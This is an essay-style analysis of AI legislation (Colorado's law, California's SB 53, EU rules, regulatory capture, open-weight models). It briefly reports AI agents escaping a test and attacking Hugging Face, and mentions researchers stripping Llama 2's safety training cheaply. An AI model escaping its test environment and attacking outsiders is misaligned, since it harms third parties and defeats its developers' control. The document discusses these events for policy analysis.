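In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law requiring companies that made or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Legislators postponed it in 2025. In May 2026, before it had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

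The more likely explanation for these failures is that so many businesses would have had to comply. Every bank, landlord and large employer in a state may have reason to oppose a general law on automated decisions, and each has a local legislator to complain to. A frontier law applies to only a handful of companies. Laws on companion chatbots also apply to relatively few, and bereaved parents are persuasive witnesses in favor of them. Hostility to anti-discrimination law itself was another obstacle. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a policy disadvantages a group but nobody can prove intent.

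Enthusiasm for AI probably mattered more than fear of it. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that they consistently stressed benefits over risks. The reports' discussions of risk tended to be brief and often left out the social conditions that make a system harmful.

Critics could reply that signing a frontier law gives a governor credit for acting on AI, which makes it easier to veto other AI bills. That may have happened in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 and then vetoed SB 7 and also AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots more strictly than SB 243. But signing bills on known risks can also make it easier to veto a frontier bill. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he pointed to the bills he had just signed on specific, known risks.

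### Small systems and everyday harms

A developer can use an ordinary laptop to train a program that scores prospective tenants, which takes far less computation than the threshold in any frontier law. Many of the systems that worry critics most also fall below these thresholds, such as the faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition that Myers West mentions in AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman Sells Superintelligent Sunshine as Protestors Call for AGI Pause*. Brennan and colleagues note that even SB 1047 would have applied to only a very narrow class of advanced models, and that much of the industry fought it anyway.

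Lowering the threshold would not help much, because SB 53 is limited by the kind of harm it addresses as much as by the size of the models it covers. If it applied to the tenant-scoring program, the developer would have to write about biological weapons and loss of control, and a rejected tenant would be no better off. The law also leaves out most everyday harm from the largest models. Whatever a court decides about ChatGPT's part in Adam Raine's death, one death is far below the law's minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

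Wang and Barocas suggest that legislators could cover these harms better by regulating the uses of AI and their effects. Programs that predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job differ technically, but all help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise similar questions about fairness, notice and the right to object, so one law can cover them all. Such a law could apply equally to a simple scoring program and to a frontier model that a landlord uses to choose between applicants. Wang and Barocas want legislators to adopt technical measures such as computation sparingly, and only after considering the alternatives.

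This is a good argument for laws like the one Colorado first passed, but a weaker one against frontier laws, because a rule for landlords does nothing about a model that breaks into other companies' computers during a test. California's chatbot and employment laws show that it, at least, did not have to choose between the two kinds of law, though a legislature that did would face a real dilemma.

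### The meaning of "safety"

In March 2024 civil-society organisations wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about the new US AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) names the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. They asked that the institute keep a broad view of AI safety, not let speculative harms overshadow those that people already suffer, and rely on tested methods for identifying and measuring harm of any kind.

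The signatories were right to worry, since the American and British institutes both later narrowed their work to security. But fear of catastrophe doesn't fully explain the change. The Trump administration objected to work on bias for its own political reasons, and would probably have stopped it even if nobody had warned about extinction. The warnings may still have affected which work continued, because officials who wanted to drop work on discrimination could keep testing for weapons and cyberattacks and still say they took AI risk seriously.

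The EU's Code of Practice is a clearer case of the problem, because its drafters ranked large-scale discrimination below weapons and loss of control although no hostile government ordered them to. This shows how a definition based on the special dangers of the most capable models can make discrimination a secondary concern, even under a law that mentions fundamental rights.

Wang explains why the choice of definition matters. People who fear extinction speak of a danger to humanity as a whole, so they seldom need to ask who would be harmed. With automated welfare or hiring, that question is unavoidable, because a system may work well for most people and badly for the same few groups every time, even when it works exactly as its designers intended. A test for accidents or misuse would not detect this harm, so officials who defined safety as the absence of both would call the system safe.

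Renaming the laws would deal with part of this problem, because narrower terms give people less reason to think a legislature has dealt with every kind of harm. SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" precisely and contains no claim to make AI safe in general.

### Can the same rules serve both purposes?

Defenders of frontier laws say that different harms need different statutes, just as nobody expects a law on nuclear power stations to protect workers from unfair dismissal. California's record supports them on chatbots and employment. But separate statutes only help if legislatures pass them, and people who face discrimination in lending or housing have had little success so far.

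Defenders also point out that audits and incident reports can reveal more than one kind of problem. The auditor laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, for example, aren't limited to frontier models. An auditing profession that developed to examine frontier models could also examine children's chatbots under SB 1119, or hiring software if the legislature required it.

Critics reply that auditors find only what they look for. Marsh argues that testing for frontier risks distracts from what a thorough audit could cover, such as how a company collects its data. Wang and Barocas point out that testers who examine a general-purpose model by itself can't see how a particular employer will instruct it, what data it will receive or whether anyone will check its answers. These details often determine whether it discriminates. An audit of the model may therefore help with weapons risks but do little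 about bias in hiring unless someone also audits the employer.

Incident reporting could more easily address both catastrophic risks and present-day harms, but California has not designed it to do so. SB 53 does not require a report when a chatbot contributes to one person's death or a model wrongly rejects thousands of qualified applicants. The law's whistleblower provisions concern catastrophic risk, so they do not protect an employee who reports such a problem either. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, so its reporting system can cover both cyberattacks and mass discrimination, at least for models on the market.

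In 2023, critics could fairly call loss of control hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. This shows that a frontier developer can lose control of its systems in a way that harms outsiders, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

Some critics have adjusted their position. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute reported that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had distinguished between real concerns about AI safety and unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She pointed to the established standards and methods of risk assessment. The distinction is reasonable and leaves plenty of room to regulate frontier companies, since an engineer can demand secure test environments and reliable monitoring without having a view about superintelligence. Critics can also say, with some justice, that the attack on Hugging Face was a present-day harm,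 and that SB 53 failed to cover it because it was written with much larger disasters in mind.

### Joining the two agendas

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The paper asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

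*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes one such connection. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. For example, existing AI might spread false information that makes people distrust health officials. If a dangerous pandemic then began, fewer people would follow official advice, and more would die. The paper presents such mechanisms as a first step and says that researchers still need to estimate how likely each one is. Until they do, legislators can't tell how much they would reduce the danger of a catastrophe by working on disinformation.

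Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a highly capable system causes a sudden disaster. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have survived. Anyone who takes the second possibility seriously has a reason to care about surveillance and concentrated power, even if they worry only about extinction. But people harmed now, such as a worker dismissed by a faulty program, deserve a remedy whether or not their cases make civilisation more fragile.

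The two agendas share some demands. Gebru and her co-authors wanted developers to document training data and model designs, and the EU's first tier of duties for general-purpose models now requires much of this. Safety advocates also support documentation, because it helps outsiders check what a model might do. Both sides want outside scrutiny and protection for employees who speak up. Senator Cantwell's framework combines the two agendas.

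States could address both frontier risks and present-day harms without completely rewriting their frontier laws. California could widen SB 53's whistleblower protections to cover serious harm to individuals, and require developers to report patterns of such harm as well as loss of control. It could pass a separate law to cover the decisions landlords, lenders and employers make with AI, which developers can't see. The wider reporting duty would be much easier to pass because it would affect only a few companies. The separate law would help more people, but it would face the opponents who have defeated or weakened similar laws since 2023.

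Even a combined agenda might leave some people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in poorer countries. Its example is disinformation campaigns in Kenya, which were causing damage before large language models existed. An American law on hiring or frontier models does not protect the Kenyan workers who label toxic text for a chatbot. They would need rules about a developer's suppliers, which none of the state laws in the table contains.

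## Do these laws favour large companies or burden open models?

Frontier laws have been easier to pass than general AI laws partly because they apply to few companies. Some critics suspect that those companies wanted them. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it regulates.

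The evidence that these laws favour large companies is weak. Most large developers have tried to stop or soften frontier laws, and the American laws spare small companies most of the cost. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem, though the laws passed so far restrict them much less than critics feared.

### Two kinds of capture

The usual argument about regulatory capture starts with established companies warning that AI is dangerous. Legislators respond with rules, and complying with them has a fixed cost, because a company needs lawyers, testers and people to write reports however many customers it has. A large company can spread that cost over more revenue than a start-up can, so fewer start-ups enter the market and the established companies face less competition. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this theory in 1971. *Law Proofing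 the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture, because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials who know little about it have to ask those firms for advice.

An executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the remedy that suits the company. There would be better evidence of capture if large developers asked for expensive rules, opposed exemptions for smaller rivals, and gained market share once the rules took effect. California's law took effect only in January 2026, too recently to judge its effect on market share, but the companies' requests are on record.

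Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Persuading legislators not to require a useful audit is therefore capture, as is persuading them to require a needless licence. But companies sometimes lobby for good rules or against bad ones, and that isn't capture.

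### What the companies asked for

In 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to require licences for advanced AI. This is the best evidence that a leading developer wanted rules that would burden newcomers. Congress never imposed the requirement, and large developers have since opposed much milder measures.

| Measure | Support | Opposition or requests for weaker rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models (2023) | Microsoft accepted rules for only the most capable models | Google opposed the stricter upper tier; an adviser to Mistral campaigned against Parliament's version |
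| SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, the founder of xAI | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Technology trade associations |
| RAISE Act (2025) and Illinois SB 315 (2026) | OpenAI | A political committee that OpenAI's president helped to fund later campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor |

This doesn't prove that large developers never want barriers to competition. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, so it would have burdened few start-ups, and large developers had little to gain from it. But according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, technology companies in general have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, though they have often turned existing regulation to their advantage.

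The clearest attempt to put costs on smaller companies came from groups that objected to SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted the main duties to cover smaller developers of powerful models too, but legislators refused. The groups had a reasonable safety argument, though large companies that wanted to burden small rivals would probably have asked for the same thing.

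Large companies gained more when legislators dropped SB 53's outside audits and cut its maximum penalty. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The removal of the audits is probably the best American example of capture weakening a rule, because the public lost a check on whether companies keep their promises. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't identify who asked for the audits to be removed.

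Anthropic most resembles the incumbent in the capture argument. It told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would hold them all to the same standard. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they can avoid new spending while forcing "competitors . . . to be operating at that level". But the competitors bound by SB 53's main duties are large developers such as Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies in its letter. The law might help Anthropic against other large developers, but it does very little to protect it from start-ups.

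### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer sent Governor Newsom a letter asking that companies following federal or international rules count as complying with the state's (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

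Constantin says OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the 2025 letter never mentioned the bill by name, and calls OpenAI's later support a change of emphasis. OpenAI backed the law only after Newsom had signed it, and then supported the New York and Illinois versions.

By September 2026 OpenAI was supporting four more California bills and calling for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two of the bills were about outside assessments and auditors, one was about children's use of companion chatbots, and one was about screening against biological threats. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had also asked California to widen SB 53. OpenAI said companies needed shared standards for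 deciding when development should slow or stop.

The attack gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible, but it can't explain the whole change, since the company had already endorsed the Illinois bill in May. The better explanation is probably the strategy Diario TI describes as "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. A company that expects national rules has good reason to want them modelled on state laws it already accepts.

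In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, State Senator Steve Padilla accuses OpenAI of proposing a ballot initiative that would write his chatbot law into the state constitution and make it very difficult to strengthen. Padilla isn't a neutral source, but if his account is right, the initiative would be an unusually subtle form of regulatory capture, in which a company weakens future regulation by making a mild rule permanent.

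### What experts say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 to find out how AI companies influence American policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers and ten with people at civil-society organisations, four of which were in Europe. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they first discussed what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then picked the most important ways to influence policy from a list.

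Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. A company can control information by not publishing it, as OpenAI did when it disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

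Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, because the expense already kept small companies out. Another said developers had no reason to seek such barriers because they hadn't yet turned their models into successful products, an argument that has since become much weaker.

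Most of the experts also thought that companies had not yet captured American policy. The researchers interviewed a small sample, chosen partly for convenience, before any state had passed a frontier law. The interviews are better evidence of how companies operate than of whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act serves the public.

A later study also found more pressure against rules than for them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles published around the EU negotiations and three AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of what they classify as capture, and the most common types included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The total probably overstates the amount of capture, since this claim may sometimes be true, and a company that makes it has captured regulation only if officials act on it and the public suffers.

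### The 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on both sides of the 2026 congressional elections. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
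| Notable donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million raised |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided just after the election | 10 of 17 |

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta had its own committee, which aimed partly to counter state regulation of AI.

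The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost in June, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates held safe seats. The candidates it backed also did not always agree with its funders. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the funders opposed.

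Public First's spending fits the classic capture argument better, because Anthropic, a leading developer, was paying to elect people who wanted more regulation. The group also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener had already written SB 1047 and SB 53, so the money can't explain those bills, but it could encourage other legislators to write bills that Anthropic likes. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores could discourage them from writing such bills. Congress may therefore become too attentive to AI companies, even though the companies disagree.

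### What compliance costs, and who pays

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The closest official figure is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, under President Biden. The department expected at most 15 companies to report and estimated that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

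SB 53 requires much more, including a safety framework and summaries of internal risk assessments. If a company employed ten people to do this work at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 million. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, and about 2% of the roughly $140 million in computing costs for a training run at the law's compute threshold. These staffing figures are only illustrative, but the true cost would have to be many times higher to determine whether a company could compete.

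Very few companies pay even this much, perhaps five to ten in the United States if Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate is right. Maldonado warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that as models use more computation, developers of fairly harmless ones will face a "compliance tax", but gives no figure for it. Hundreds of models are projected to exceed the threshold by 2030, but fewer companies will be affected, since one company may release a dozen models.

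Small companies are more exposed in Europe, where the rules have no revenue test. At the same prices, a training run at the EU's lower threshold costs about $14 million, and a $3 million compliance team would add more than a fifth to that. Europe's rules for high-risk uses affect far more small firms than its rules for the largest models do. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and that checks might add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The usual capture argument therefore applies better to the high-risk rules, which many critics of frontier regulation prefer, than to the rules for the largest models.

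Exempting companies below a threshold gives them a reason to stay just under it. A developer planning its first frontier model could cut the training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26, lose very little performance and avoid SB 53 altogether. The revenue threshold is harder to exploit. Few companies would turn away customers to save a few million dollars, and a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together. But if a large company buys a small frontier developer, the heavier duties may apply to that developer from the following year, which makes the purchase slightly less attractive.

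California also tried to help smaller developers directly. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to the kind of hardware large companies own. If the state builds it, CalCompute could do more for competition than the exemptions, because computing power costs far more than paperwork. But the law requires only a plan, and even that depends on funding from the legislature.

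Stricter laws would strengthen the regulatory capture argument. If developers needed a licence before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, a six-month delay could ruin a start-up but barely affect a large company.

### Why open-weight models are hard to regulate

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send in questions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, outside experts can examine an open model, but people can also alter it to make deepfake pornography or propaganda.

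Shutdown and monitoring duties assume that the developer still controls the model. OpenAI can block a ChatGPT user who asks for help with nerve gas, but a developer that has published a model's weights doesn't see the question when someone runs a copy on their own computer. The developer can't switch off that copy either, and may never learn that it was involved in an incident. Built-in safeguards offer limited protection. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 per model.

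Critics feared that SB 1047 would make open release impossible by making developers responsible for shutting down copies they no longer controlled. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and made anyone who retrained a model at great expense responsible for the new version. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications. A developer that knew people could remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars might have struggled to justify publishing a model that was dangerous without them. The bill would therefore have been an obstacle to some open releases, but only of very expensive models that posed an unreasonable risk.

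SB 53 avoids most of this conflict. It treats publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it, so the developer must make the same reports as for a closed model but doesn't have to shut the model down or monitor its users. The rules on protecting weights from theft apply only to weights the developer hasn't released. Trade associations wanted the law to state that developers aren't responsible for models that outsiders have substantially modified. Legislators did not add this, so it is somewhat unclear whether a developer is responsible for incidents involving a modified copy.

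The EU exempts open-source developers from most documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines interpret "open source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it restricts commercial use or requires very large companies to ask permission, so Meta's Llama models probably fall outside the exemption. For open models that do pose systemic risk, the Code of Practice sensibly ends the duty to protect a model's weights when the developer publishes them.

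### Concentrated power and irreversible release

Supporters of open models fear that stricter rules would leave a few companies in charge of a technology that everyone needs. Those companies could raise prices, refuse customers or decide which questions a model answers. Governments could also pressure them. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company withdrew them from the public. A business running an open model on its own computers would have kept its copy. The Assembly committee also warns that if hospitals and banks all rely on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt them all.

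How much a law concentrates power depends on what it requires. Open developers can publish test results as easily as closed ones, so requiring this doesn't concentrate power. Requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would, because open developers can't control copies that others have downloaded. The emergency powers that California is considering could have the same effect if legislators applied them carelessly.

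The main reply to the complaint that these laws burden open models is that nobody can recall released weights. If a company discovers that its closed model helps people make pathogens, it can change the model or take it offline that day. If it had published the weights, thousands of people might keep the dangerous version forever. Regulators therefore have a good reason to demand more certainty that a model is safe before an open release than before a closed one.

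Most open models add little danger because they are no more capable than models people can already download, so the danger isn't a good reason to discourage open models in general. For the few that are more capable, a developer could first offer the model through its own servers, watch for serious misuse for several months, and then publish the weights. This delay would leave open models further behind closed ones and somewhat reduce competition. A strict rule in one country might also send users to models from another. Californians can already download DeepSeek's models, and the state would find it hard to collect a fine from a company in China.
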